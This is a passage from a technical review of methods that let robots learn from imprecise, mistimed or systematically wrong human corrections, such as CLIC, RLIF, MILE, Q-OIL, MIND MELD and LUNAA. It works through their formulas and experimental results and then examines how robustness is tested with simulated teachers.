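Averaging works much worse on those corrections. In one dimension, with Gaussian noise and λ = 0.5, the variance of a correction's error is half the squared distance between the robot's action and the right one. An early correction, given when the robot is 1 away from the right action, has an error variance of 0.5. A late one, given at a distance of 0.1, has a variance of 0.005. Their average has a variance of 0.126, about 25 times that of the late correction alone. With balls, the late correction narrows the range of acceptable actions the most, and the early one hardly interferes.

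The ball is a bad choice for relative corrections, because the teacher's action is only a step towards the right one. In the steering example, a ball around −0.1 with a radius of less than 0.2 doesn't contain 0.1. The variant of CLIC that uses balls had a success rate of zero when *Beyond Behavior Cloning* tested it with relative corrections. The designer therefore has to know what kind of correction the teacher is giving.

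### Moving probability into the set

Imitation learning usually minimises −log π(a⁺|s), which rewards the policy for choosing one particular action, whereas CLIC rewards it for choosing any acceptable action. CLIC takes the current policy's action probabilities, sets those outside the acceptable set A to zero, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then trains the policy towards this new distribution.

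Let P(A) be the total probability that the policy gives to acceptable actions. Inside the set, the target is π(a|s)/P(A). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it comes to

L = −log P(A)

If the policy chooses an acceptable action 20% of the time, the target makes each acceptable action five times as likely, and the loss is 1.61. If the policy always chooses acceptable actions, the loss is zero, regardless of which ones it chooses.

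Weighting the target by the current policy matters because a half-space is so large. An unweighted target would spread evenly over the whole set, including actions that earlier corrections had ruled out. The weighting lets a new correction rule out some actions without changing the relative probabilities the policy gives to the rest.

CLIC also softens the edge of the set, so that an action just outside loses some probability instead of all of it. For the half-space, such a weight can be written as

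w(a) = 1 / (1 + exp((‖a − a⁺‖ − ‖a − a⁻‖)/T))

An action on the boundary gets a weight of 0.5. The temperature T sets how gradual the boundary is, and the boundary becomes sharp again as T approaches zero. The target is now proportional to w(a)·π(a|s). With T = 0.2 and a correction of length 0.4, an action directly behind the robot's own action still gets a weight of 0.12, compared with 0.88 for an action directly beyond the teacher's.

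### Tests with an imprecise teacher

Zhaoting Li and colleagues tested CLIC on four simulated robot tasks and repeated each test three times. The simulated teacher gave corrections either with the Gaussian noise described above (λ = 0.5) or in a direction 45° off. The table shows the average success rates with Gaussian noise.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| CLIC, its two main variants | 0.906 and 0.933 |
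| Ambient Diffusion Policy | 0.795 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.340 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.172 |

Ambient Diffusion Policy is a version of Diffusion Policy for imperfect data. It uses a poor label only in stages of training where the added noise is large enough to mask the label's error. In the experiment, it also received the correct action, presumably so that it could calculate the size of each error. No real robot has that information, which makes CLIC's lead over this method more impressive.

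The difference between Diffusion Policy and CLIC fits the explanation that flexible policies overfit imprecise labels. HG-DAgger's result fits it less well, because HG-DAgger normally trains a simpler policy that averages its labels, yet it did worst. Averaging may have failed because these tasks can be done in more than one way, or because large errors in early corrections skewed the average, but the table alone isn't enough to tell which.

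Diffusion Policy did about as badly with corrections that were 45° off, with an average of roughly 0.30, and Implicit BC averaged 0.32. (The paper prints 0.399 and 0.429, but those averages cover only three tasks, and both methods failed almost completely on the other one.)

Zhaoting Li and colleagues used different settings for CLIC in the noisy tests than in the tests with accurate feedback, presumably to leave more room for error. With λ = 0.5 in three dimensions, a half-space whose boundary lies midway between the robot's action and the teacher's would exclude the right action 57% of the time, because that is how often such a correction is worse than none. If the boundary ran through the robot's own action, the half-space would exclude the right action only 8% of the time. Someone training a real robot would have to choose these settings without knowing how imprecise the teacher is, and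 CANDERE-COACH has the same difficulty with the error rate.

CLIC also ran on a real robot in a task called Insert-T, in which the robot has to fit a T-shaped object into place. Nobody added artificial noise to the corrections. CLIC succeeded in 80% of attempts from difficult starting positions, compared with 30% and 10% for the two other methods. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure robustness, because there is no record of how many of the corrections were wrong or by how much.

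*Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by the same first author, trains a diffusion policy on actions sampled from the acceptable sets instead of on the corrected actions. The policy outputs short sequences of actions, so each set contains sequences rather than single actions. The teacher's intervention is the positive example, and the robot's own plan is the negative one.

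### What a reversed correction does

The proof that CLIC's policy converges to correct actions requires every set to contain a correct action. Reversed corrections break that condition, but the tests contain hardly any. The directional errors are too small to reverse a correction, and Gaussian noise makes a correction go at least as far backwards as it should have gone forwards only about 0.2% of the time. The 90% success rates are therefore evidence of how CLIC performs with imprecise teachers, but little evidence of how it performs with teachers who confuse left and right.

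Suppose the third correction in the four-correction example is reversed, so the teacher pushes the robot from (0.6, 0.6) up to (0.6, 1) instead of down. Now only actions with y above 0.8 are acceptable, which excludes the right action, with y at 0.3. The robot tries the centre of the remaining strip, (0.6, 0.9), and the teacher correctly pushes it down by 0.4. That correction makes only actions with y below 0.7 acceptable. No action satisfies both conditions, so the intersection is empty. Further corrections can't bring the right action back, because they never add actions to the intersection.

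CLIC doesn't fail this abruptly, because it never computes the intersection. It adds up the loss over the stored corrections. Suppose that in some state a share f of the sets contain the right action and the others contain only one particular wrong action. The policy gives the right action a probability p, and the total loss is proportional to

−f·log p − (1 − f)·log(1 − p)

This is lowest when p equals f, so with sharp edges CLIC copies reversed corrections in the same proportions as ordinary imitation does.

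The soft edge improves on this. Let v be the weight that an action outside the set keeps, with 1 − v for an action inside it. The best p is then

p = (f − v) / (1 − 2v)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With v at 0.12, as in the earlier example, a policy whose teacher reverses 10% of corrections takes the right action every time. The soft edge absorbs the mistakes completely as long as their share is no larger than v. If the teacher reverses 40% of corrections, though, p rises only from 0.60 to 0.63.

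Raising v to 0.4 would in principle deal with that teacher too, but with the weight function above, T would have to be about two and a half times the length of the correction. Each correction would then multiply the odds in favour of its side by only 1.5, the same factor that Advise uses for a teacher with a consistency of 0.6. The learner would need many more corrections. Because the same temperature has to work for both kinds of teacher, the sets would also lose most of the precision that makes them useful with a merely clumsy one.

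The sets from two corrections may also fail to overlap when both corrections are right, as with two routes around an obstacle. A flexible policy trained with this loss keeps both routes, but the sets alone don't show whether the second route is another good one or a mistake.

### Looking for simpler behaviour near the demonstrations

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) also uses sets of actions, but its method, Counter-BC, learns offline from a fixed collection of demonstrations. The robot doesn't act during training and nobody corrects it, so there is no robot action to compare with the teacher's. Counter-BC therefore treats every action within a fixed distance Δ of the demonstrated one as something the person might have meant.

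The part of its loss that keeps the policy close to the demonstrations turns out to be the same as CLIC's with sharp edges. Writing C for the set of nearby actions, the loss for one demonstrated action is

L = −log P(C) + H

where H is the entropy of the policy's choices within the set, a measure of how spread out they are. CLIC is satisfied with any policy that stays inside the set. Counter-BC also pushes it to settle on one action there.

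Sagheb and Losey argue that treating a correction as a range of acceptable actions leads to simpler behaviour. They suggest that people usually have a fairly simple rule in mind, and that their mistakes make it look more complicated. Given some freedom in each state, a neural network tends to choose similar actions in similar states, which smooths out the mistakes. This smoothness has to come from the network because the entropy term doesn't enforce it by itself: a policy could be confident in every state and still choose very different actions in similar states.

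The policy that Counter-BC learns depends heavily on Δ, as a small example shows. A simulated teacher demonstrates a V-shaped rule, a = |s| − 0.5, with random errors of up to ±0.5. With Δ at 0, Counter-BC is the same as behavioural cloning and fits the noise. At 0.5, every set of acceptable actions contains the right one, and the policy comes closer to a clean V. At 2, the sets are so wide that a straight line satisfies them, and the policy no longer reproduces the V. The first version of the paper advised raising Δ towards the full range of actions for novice teachers. The revised version scales actions to a maximum length of 1 and recommends a Δ between 0.2 and 0.5. If Δ is much larger than the teacher's errors, Counter-BC can do worse than behavioural cloning.

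Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC with synthetic errors and with demonstrations by 20 students, who drove a car through an intersection, balanced a pole on a cart and raced a car around a track. They also used an existing set of 300 demonstrations in which six people of varying skill steered a robot arm to pick up a can. Counter-BC improved on behavioural cloning by 10% at the intersection, 39% with the pole and 21% with the can. The improvement in the car race was 2,370%, mainly because behavioural cloning had learned so little there.

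Counter-BC's advantage grew with the size of the errors, except in the car race, where every method performed at chance level under the largest errors. It lost some comparisons when the synthetic teacher was exactly right apart from occasional errors. A rival method that concentrates on the most common action sometimes did better there, because the most common action was the right one.

In the last experiment, the same 20 people each used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey for two minutes. They sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. Sagheb and Losey trained policies on between 10 and 160 seconds of this data, 50 times for each method. The policies trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with the other three methods, and took less time per hit.

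These are real human errors, which makes the result more persuasive than most in this field. But the training data were single moments drawn at random from about 48,000 in all 20 people's recordings. Even the largest training set, with 3,200 moments, would include only about two from a misjudgement that lasted thirty moments. This sampling breaks up long mistakes and dilutes each person's habits, so the errors in the training data were closer to independent noise than a single teacher's would be. Sagheb and Losey make a similar point about their synthetic teachers, which earned about the same average rewards as the students (13.1 against 12.3 at the intersection, and 26.6 against 30.3 with the pole) but didn't necessarily make the same kinds of mistake.

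Counter-BC is less suited than CLIC to tasks with several good solutions. If some demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, Sagheb and Losey expect the trained policy to settle on one route. That is harmless if either route works, but if the demonstrators were pursuing different goals, the robot would learn only one of those goals.

The method also can't handle most reversed actions. Actions are scaled to a maximum length of 1, so a full-strength movement in the opposite direction is 2 away from the right one. Most of the experiments used a Δ of 0.4, and a set of that size contains the right action only if the reversed movement was no longer than 0.2.

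## Judging feedback by its results and by who gave it

Most of the methods so far compare feedback with other feedback, or with predictions the learner formed from it, so they miss systematic errors. For example, a teacher who wrongly believes that blue objects belong in the left box gives the same corrections as a teacher would if the left box were correct.

To tell these two teachers apart, the learner needs evidence other than the labels. It can use the outcome of the task or knowledge of the teacher, such as what mistakes this person usually makes in corrections, when they tend to step in, or how they behave when unsure.

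### Checking evaluations against the reward

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources) for tasks that have a correct reward. The reward can be crude, such as 100 points for reaching the goal and a small penalty for each step. A learner could eventually learn the task from that reward alone, but it makes little progress until it first reaches the goal by chance. The teacher is meant to speed up learning, so a learner with no teacher is a useful benchmark.

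REPaIR records each state, action and evaluation during an attempt. When the attempt ends, it adds up the reward. For every state and action it remembers R(s, a), the highest total of any attempt in which that pair occurred, and rescales it to

q = (R(s, a) − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest of all the remembered totals. REPaIR's trust in an approval is q, and its trust in a disapproval is 1 − q. It keeps evaluations whose trust reaches an upper threshold, inverts those at or below a lower threshold, and discards the rest.

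In the simulated test, the learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. Finishing correctly earned 100 points, finishing too early lost 10, and every other step lost 1, so the best possible total is 94. Suppose the lowest remembered total is −30 and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.35, the values Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose for Policy Shaping. If the teacher disapproves of a move that the learner once made on its way to 94 points, q is 1 and the trust in the disapproval is 0, so REPaIR turns it into an approval. If the teacher approves of finishing after only three objects, the best total for that action is −13 and q is about 0.14, so REPaIR discards the approval.

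The same calculation can make REPaIR reverse correct feedback. Suppose the learner needlessly takes an object out of a bin, the teacher rightly disapproves, and the learner then puts the object back and finishes with 92 points. Then q is 0.98, the trust in the disapproval is 0.02, and REPaIR turns the disapproval into praise. The total score for an attempt can separate success from failure, but it is a poor measure of small mistakes along the way.

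Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose a share of the states at random, and the teacher gave correct feedback in those states and wrong feedback in the rest. The test is unusual because these errors are systematic. They added REPaIR to Policy Shaping and to TAMER-P and TAMER-W, two ways of combining TAMER with a reward. TAMER-P follows the teacher's predicted preference with a probability that shrinks over time, and TAMER-W adds predicted approval to the value of each action. All three methods have a setting for how much to trust the teacher. The version with REPaIR kept one fixed setting and was compared with the plain method at ten different settings. In the table, the first number is the percentage of those ten settings that REPaIR beat, and the second is the percentage that beat REPaIR. The rest were statistical ties.

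| States with correct feedback | Policy Shaping | TAMER-P | TAMER-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 / 40 | 70 / 20 | 70 / 20 |
| 20% | 60 / 0 | 70 / 20 | 70 / 10 |
| 40% | 100 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| 60% | 50 / 30 | 0 / 40 | 30 / 40 |
| 80% | 50 / 20 | 0 / 40 | 30 / 30 |
| 100% | 60 / 30 | 30 / 50 | 10 / 60 |

REPaIR helped most when the teacher was wrong in more than half of the states. With a better teacher, it often made the two TAMER methods worse, and with a perfect teacher, it performed worse than at least half of the TAMER settings. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues attribute this to REPaIR not fully trusting good feedback. Turning disapproval of small mistakes into approval may also have contributed.

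REPaIR beat a learner that ignored feedback only when at least 60% of the states had correct feedback. TAMER-P needed at least 80%. When the teacher was wrong in every state, reversing all the feedback would have made it correct, but REPaIR still didn't beat the learner that ignored feedback. This is probably because by the time REPaIR has received enough rewards to tell which evaluations to invert, it has already learned much of the task from those rewards.

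REPaIR also ran on a real robot arm that learned to grasp a cup, with an object detector as the teacher instead of a person. The detector approved when the gripper moved closer to the cup. It made mistakes when the arm blocked the camera's view, which was fully blocked in 25% of positions and partly blocked in another 12.5%. Over five runs per method, REPaIR scored an average of 1,788, compared with 1,680 for Policy Shaping with high trust and 1,027 with low trust. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

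### Learning from the fact of an intervention

Many robot tasks have no convenient reward. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) derive one from the teacher's interventions, arguing that people often notice a mistake more easily than they can correct it. They give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid situations in which the driver has to brake.

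RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) gives the learner a reward of −1 for the step just before the teacher takes over and 0 for every other step. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the total reward, with later penalties discounted slightly. The best policy is therefore the one that leads to the fewest interventions. RLIF stores the teacher's actions along with the learner's, but it doesn't assume they are correct.

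In the simulated tests, the teacher had two separate skills. One policy produced the corrective actions, and a separate value function Q, an estimate of how much reward each action would eventually lead to, decided when to step in:

P(intervention) = β if Q(s, teacher's action) > Q(s, learner's action) + δ, otherwise 1 − β

With β at 0.95, the teacher intervened 95% of the time when it had a clearly better action and 5% of the time when it did not. The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand and moving two simulated bodies, Walker and Hopper, forward. A score of 100 matches a reference expert. The last column shows RLIF with a teacher who intervened at random moments.

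| Task | Teacher's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF | RLIF, random timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 73.5 | 88.5 | 42.9 |
| Pen | about 40 | 60.0 | 80.9 | 34.1 |
| Pen | about 10 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walker | about 110 | 53.6 | 109.0 | 106.5 |
| Walker | about 70 | 44.8 | 99.7 | 75.6 |
| Walker | about 20 | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 80.3 | 109.2 | 93.8 |
| Hopper | about 40 | 40.7 | 108.4 | 103.9 |
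| Hopper | about 15 | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

RLIF far surpassed the weakest teachers, while HG-DAgger got worse as its teacher did. In another variant of HG-DAgger, the teacher controlled Walker about 85% of the time, at random moments. That learner nearly matched its teachers, scoring 112.7, 69.7 and 19.7 with teachers who scored about 110, 70 and 20. Corrections from a bad teacher can be worse than none. In Hopper, behavioural cloning without corrections scored 64.8, while HG-DAgger with the weakest teacher scored 25.2.

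Bad teachers don't explain all of RLIF's lead. HG-DAgger scored only 53.6 in Walker even with an excellent teacher, perhaps because that teacher stepped in too rarely to provide enough data. RLIF also did surprisingly well in Hopper when the teacher stepped in at random times, although random timing contains no information about the learner's mistakes. RLIF started with 50 expert demonstrations in its memory there, which may explain much of its success.

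The main tests don't show whether a person who acts badly would still know when to step in, because the timing came from a good value function even when the teacher's actions were terrible. Luo and colleagues also tried worse value functions in Walker. With the weakest teacher, the score fell from 102.9 to 66.8 when the value function came from data at a 60% level, and to 33.6 when it came from data at a 10% level. A score of 33.6 is still better than HG-DAgger's 11.9, but most of the benefit was gone.

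Their theory makes the same point. Let V\* be the value of the best possible policy, V_act the value of the teacher's own policy and V_judge that of the policy by which the teacher judges the learner. Under their model of when the teacher intervenes, the learned policy falls short of V\* by at most

min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_act) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the learner disagrees with those two policies and γ is the discount factor. The corresponding bound for DAgger has only V\* − V_act in the first term. A teacher with good judgement can therefore make up for clumsy hands. The proof requires β to be above 0.5, so a teacher who makes the wrong decision about intervening 40% of the time still qualifies, given enough data. A teacher who always steps in when the robot correctly passes an obstacle on the left does not, because in that situation the decision is wrong every time.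 RLIF then teaches the robot to avoid the correct route.

Luo and colleagues also had a person teach a real robot arm with a 3D mouse, starting from five deliberately imperfect demonstrations. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95% of trials. The researchers did not measure how many of the person's interventions were badly timed.

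### When people step in

RLIF ignores what the teacher does during a takeover, and most imitation methods ignore when the takeover happens. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, use both by modelling the teacher's decision to intervene. In their example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person is likely to grab the controls if they expect the robot to hit the jar, and more likely if the jar is glass rather than plastic.

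In MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning), the probability that the teacher steps in with action a is

Φ(Q(s, a) − Q̂ − c)

where Q̂ is the average value of what the teacher expects the robot to do, c is the effort of intervening, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If c is 1 and the teacher's action is worth 3 more than the expected one, as with the glass jar, the probability is Φ(2), or 98%. If it is worth only 0.5 more, as with the plastic jar, the probability is 31%.

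MILE has no reward from which to calculate these values, so it infers them from the policy it is learning. It assumes that a teacher chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their values, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. MILE trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for the teacher's expectations of the robot, to predict both the takeovers and the corrective actions. A teacher's decision not to take over is also evidence, but unlike in CEILing, it suggests only that the expected improvement was not worth the effort.

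In four simulated tasks, with 15 attempts in each, MILE did at least as well as every method it was compared with, including HG-DAgger and RLIF. RLIF's own tests used 500 attempts. However, the simulated teacher followed MILE's model of intervention, which gave MILE an advantage. With a human teacher and a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a hole, MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

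Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same robot, to see whether the model could predict when they would intervene. The model did better than a neural network trained on the earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no intervention. People intervened 30–40% of the time, so always predicting no intervention would have been right 60–70% of the time. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

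None of these tests included deliberately wrong corrections, and MILE has little protection against wrong corrections that are consistent. It assumes that teachers are about 20 times less likely to choose an action worth 3 less than the best one. Serious mistakes should then be rare, so a wrong correction that keeps recurring looks like a good action. Korkmaz and Bıyık also assume that people know fairly well what the robot is about to do.

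RLIF and MILE both model the timing of interventions as depending only on the current state, and more recent data cast doubt on this. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot for about 200,000 steps across three manipulation tasks. They trained a separate policy on each task's reward and used its value estimates to judge what people did. Relative to the best action, the learner's action was about as good when people intervened as when they did not. But people tended to intervene after the estimated value of the robot's situation had stalled or fallen for a while.

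A late intervention makes it harder for RLIF to identify the mistake. If the teacher waits twenty steps before taking over, the penalty falls on the last of those steps, although the mistake came earlier. Reinforcement learning passes the penalty back to earlier actions, but with a discount factor of 0.99, an action twenty steps earlier gets 82% of it, and the harmless actions in between get at least that much. The learner therefore needs many more attempts to work out which action was the mistake.

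Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the usual model with a simple rule:

P(intervention) = α if V(s now) − V(s k steps ago) < δ, otherwise β

Here V is the estimated value of the situation, α and β are two fixed probabilities, and δ is the least progress that counts as satisfactory. They tuned k and δ on human data. Simulated teachers that followed this rule ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real users did, while the other models of timing tested matched the human ranking less well. The result suggests that a realistic model of timing can change which method looks best, though it comes from only six algorithms and eight people.

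### Using corrections as suggestions

The corrections in the same recordings were often poor. Their estimated values were lower than those of the reference policy's actions and of the demonstrations people gave. The learner's final policy tended to choose other actions in the same states. Some of this gap may not be due to error. The final policy and the people succeeded about equally often, in roughly 70–80% of attempts, and Teegavarapu and colleagues suspect that they had settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A value function trained on one solution may well undervalue steps towards the other.

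Their method, Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning), therefore treats a correction as something worth trying. It needs a reward for completing the task, and adds a bonus b whenever the teacher is in control. This is almost the reverse of RLIF, which penalises the step before a takeover. The danger is that the learner discovers it can earn bonuses by getting into trouble. Q-OIL prevents this with two value estimates. The first, Q_task, learns from the task's reward alone. The second, which guides the policy, learns to match

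r + b + γ·Q_task(next state, next action)

where r is the task's reward for the current step, and b is zero unless the teacher is in control. As the future part of the sum comes from Q_task, the bonus raises the value of the corrective action and doesn't spread to the mistakes that led up to it.

The size of b also limits how much harm a bad correction can do. Once Q_task is accurate, the second estimate ranks a wrong correction above the best action only if the correction reduces task reward by less than b. A smaller imitation term still pulls the policy towards the teacher's actions, so this protection is incomplete. As the robot improves and people intervene less, bonuses make up less of the stored data. Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. Q-OIL also improved two-armed robots that ran large pretrained vision-language-action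 models.

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, let the balance between teacher and reward vary from state to state. They noticed that people hanging a decorative knot moved in much the same way each time while picking it up, but varied a good deal in the parts that needed precision. Their method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to the human actions in each state, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The policy then maximises the task's reward under the constraint

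|π(s) − μ(s)| ≤ κ·σ(s)

where κ is a constant. The learner has to stay close to the teacher where people are consistent and may follow the reward where they vary. A separate network learns how heavily to penalise violations in each state. On real robots, SiLRI reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time that HIL-SERL needed, a leading system that also combines rewards with human takeovers. It also reached 100% on long tasks that defeated other reinforcement-learning methods.

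That is strong evidence for handling clumsiness this way, but the rule fails when the error is systematic. If an operator always aims about 2 cm too far to the left, with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm, and κ is 1, the constraint keeps the learner at least 1.8 cm from the target. The reward could reveal the mistake, but SiLRI lets it override people's actions only where those actions are inconsistent.

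### Measuring how one teacher deviates

A learner without a reward can still correct for a teacher's habit if it knows the habit in advance. In *MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues measure each teacher on calibration tasks with known correct answers. The teachers watch recorded drives in a simulator, some successful and some not, and turn a steering wheel as they think the car should steer, although the car doesn't respond. A path planner and a controller calculate the correct steering for every moment of each drive.

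A neural network then learns to predict the difference between a person's steering and the correct steering. One of its inputs is the person's steering for a short time before and after the moment in question. (The later part is available because the correction happens after the drive.) Another is w, a short list of numbers that describes the individual's style. The corrected label is

label = a + d(steering before and after, w)

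where a is what the person did and d is the predicted difference. For a driver who always turns the wheel too little and too late, the network can learn to enlarge the movement and shift it earlier. A second part of the network has to recover w from the person's steering and the predicted correction, which stops the system from ignoring individual differences.

Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people, then froze it and had 42 new people complete the same calibration tasks so that the software could fit each person's style, w. On those tasks, the corrections brought the new people's labels 37.6% closer to the right answers. The fitted style correlated with whether people turned too much or too little (−0.47) and with whether they reacted early or late (0.49).

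Each of the 42 participants then taught a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles. They did this once with MIND MELD, once with DAgger and once with behavioural cloning, in random order. The car reached the ball 2.1 times as often with MIND MELD as with DAgger, and 2.6 times as often as with behavioural cloning. People whose feedback was more delayed tended to benefit more from MIND MELD (a correlation of 0.36). Participants also rated the work as lighter with MIND MELD than with DAgger, although they did the same thing in both.

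This is among the best evidence that correcting real people's errors helps a learner, but it concerns a particular kind of error. The network receives the person's steering but no information about the road, so it can correct late turns but can't detect a confident turn towards the wrong side of an obstacle. DAgger was also a weak baseline here because, as Kelly and colleagues argue, people label badly when the car doesn't respond to them. Schrum and colleagues left out HG-DAgger, which avoids this problem, because they regard it as complementary to MIND MELD.

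Calibration also takes time and requires correct answers. The calibration used 16 recorded drives, the first four for practice, and 76 other people had to complete them before the method could help anyone. The new task has to resemble the calibration tasks, and the person's style has to stay the same, though Schrum and colleagues expect it to change over longer periods. In a simulator with a known map, a planner can supply the right answers, but for folding clothes or loading a dishwasher, someone would first have to produce calibration tasks with known solutions.

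### Combining consistency, reward and hesitation

Scherf and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence in LUNAA (learning from unreliable action advice). The teacher names an action before the robot moves, and the robot may refuse it. For each state and each piece of advice, LUNAA calculates three scores between 0 and 1.

The first is consistency. If N is the number of recent pieces of advice in a state (at most ten), and N_a of them recommended action a, then

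c = max(0, (N_a/N − 0.5) / 0.5)

An action that the teacher recommends every time scores 1, but one that the teacher recommends six times out of ten scores only 0.2. LUNAA therefore penalizes careless teachers heavily, even when most of their recommendations are right.

The second score, o, applies REPaIR's formula for q to advice. It compares the best total reward from attempts that included this advice with the best and worst totals for other advice. The third, b, looks for signs of hesitation in the teacher's behaviour. Part of it comes from the response time RT:

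1 − (RT − RT_low) / (RT_high − RT_low), limited to between 0 and 1

The other part measures how much the teacher's face moves while they decide. In one version, b is the average of the two, smoothed over repeated advice in the same state. The trust in the advice is the lowest of the three scores:

trust = min(c, o, b)

so one bad score is enough to make LUNAA suspicious. It rejects advice with probability 1 − trust, or with a probability that rises over the course of training if that is higher. By the end it relies mainly on what it has learned from the reward.

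Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA in a grid of twenty squares, where the learner had to reach a goal and avoid fire. A simulated teacher gave advice for the first 20 attempts and was wrong in only one square. In one version it picked one of the three wrong moves there at random, and in the other it always advised "up". They mainly compared LUNAA with a method that relies less on the teacher over time, by the same amount in every state.

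When the teacher's wrong moves were random, scoring advice by consistency and past reward was enough for LUNAA to learn faster than both the comparison method and a learner without a teacher. When the wrong advice was always "up", the two scores gave LUNAA no detectable advantage over the comparison method (p = 0.605). Both methods also learned more slowly than a learner without a teacher, even though the advice was wrong in only one square and correct in all the others.

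The consistency score can't detect this mistake, since "up" scores a perfect 1. The reward also failed to reveal it, and one likely reason is that a robot that obeys the advice never observes what would have happened if it had acted differently. Another problem is that the algorithm, as printed, records advice for scoring before the robot decides whether to follow it. If the robot rejects "up", moves right instead and reaches the goal, the algorithm credits the high total to "up". Ignoring bad advice could therefore restore the robot's trust in that advice.

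When Scherf and colleagues added simulated hesitation, LUNAA learned faster than all the alternatives, even when the wrong advice was consistent. But the simulated teacher's hesitation was very easy to interpret. Correct advice usually had a certainty score of 0.8 to 1 and wrong advice a score of 0 to 0.2, and the signal was misleading only 5% of the time. LUNAA could cope with a teacher who hesitated when giving half of the correct advice, but when the teacher seemed certain about half of the wrong advice, LUNAA learned more slowly than it did without a teacher.

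To see how real people behave, Scherf and colleagues asked 28 people to advise a robot that sorted objects into two boxes. In the first task, the objects and the box labels were blue or orange, but the correct box depended on the object's weight, which only the robot could sense. As intended, people gave good advice about reaching for and grasping the objects, but much more wrong advice about which box to use. With the recorded advice, a version of LUNAA that used only consistency and past reward learned faster than both the comparison method and learning without advice.

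That seems to contradict the result in the grid, since sorting by colour is a consistent mistake. The explanation is probably that the robot's state included the object's weight and the gripper's position but not the object's colour. The colours didn't match the weights, so a person who always sorted by colour would send heavy objects sometimes to one box and sometimes to the other. Without colour in the state, that advice looks inconsistent, and the consistency score catches it. If the state had included colour, the same advice would have looked perfectly consistent.

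In another task, people knew that weight mattered but not the cutoffs between light, medium and heavy. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to advise on unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds on familiar ones, so response time does show when people know they are guessing. But the resulting scores were far less clear-cut than in the simulation. The median combined score was 0.90 for unfamiliar objects and 1.0 for familiar ones, so hesitation alone would make LUNAA reject typical advice about an unfamiliar object only about 10% of the time. Facial movement added little. The software couldn't read bearded faces reliably, which ruled out seven people, and it rated most of the remaining advice as certain. Scherf and colleagues did not test whether the human cues made the robot learn faster.

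They ran the colour task both with and without telling people the result of each attempt. People who didn't learn the results answered the sorting questions slightly faster than the other questions, with a median of 1.60 seconds against 1.81, although their sorting advice was wrong more often. A robot that treated faster answers as more certain would have given the most weight to their answers on the questions they misunderstood. People who saw the results had reason to doubt the rule, and they took longer over the sorting questions than over the others.

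## How robustness is tested with simulated teachers

In Scherf and colleagues' project, the simulated teacher hesitated in a way that was easy to read, unlike the 28 people who took part. This difference matters for other methods too, because nearly all the evidence that a learner can cope with 40% wrong feedback comes from simulated teachers.

### The standard recipe

Li and colleagues' Cart Pole test of CANDERE-COACH is typical. They trained an expert policy to serve as the teacher, using an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm for 100,000 steps. On every tenth step of the learner's training, a script compared the learner's action with the expert's and gave positive feedback if the two matched and negative feedback if they didn't. The script flipped this feedback with a fixed probability before passing it to the learner. Feedback stopped after 1,000 evaluations. Li and colleagues ran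 each method, including the baselines, with ten random seeds, and scored the learners by the game's own points, which the learners never received during training.

Tests also differ in when the teacher gives feedback, which matters more than one might expect. In *From Action Labels to Sets*, the teacher checks every second step and corrects the learner only if their actions differ by more than 0.2, so a learner that has mastered the task gets no feedback, right or wrong. With Gaussian noise, this teacher also becomes more precise as the learner improves, because smaller corrections carry less noise. The Cart Pole teacher keeps judging good actions at the full error rate until the budget runs out. Real teachers could behave in either way.

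A test can also include many trials but few training runs. In the CLIC tests, each run's final success rate is averaged over the last eight training episodes, with ten trials after each. Three runs give 240 trials per method and task, but because the policy was trained only three times, these trials provide little evidence about how much the outcome depends on luck during training.

The next table compares the main tests of five methods from the earlier sections.

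| Method | Type of error | Rate or size | Independent errors? | What the learner gets besides the feedback | People also tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICREATe | Random wrong action; inverted evaluation | 40% of feedback | Yes | Nothing about the errors; in some runs, error-free answers to conflict queries | Yes: 14 people trained a game player, and an expert taught a real robot |
| CANDERE-COACH | Inverted evaluation | 20%, 30% and 40% of feedback | Yes | The error rate and a small set of correct labels | No |
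| CLIC | Gaussian noise; wrong angle; corrections to one arm only | Variance of half the squared distance to the right action; 45° | Yes for the noise; the one-arm limit is a fixed restriction | No error rate, but researchers choose the size and shape of the acceptable sets | Yes, on a real robot, without a count of errors |
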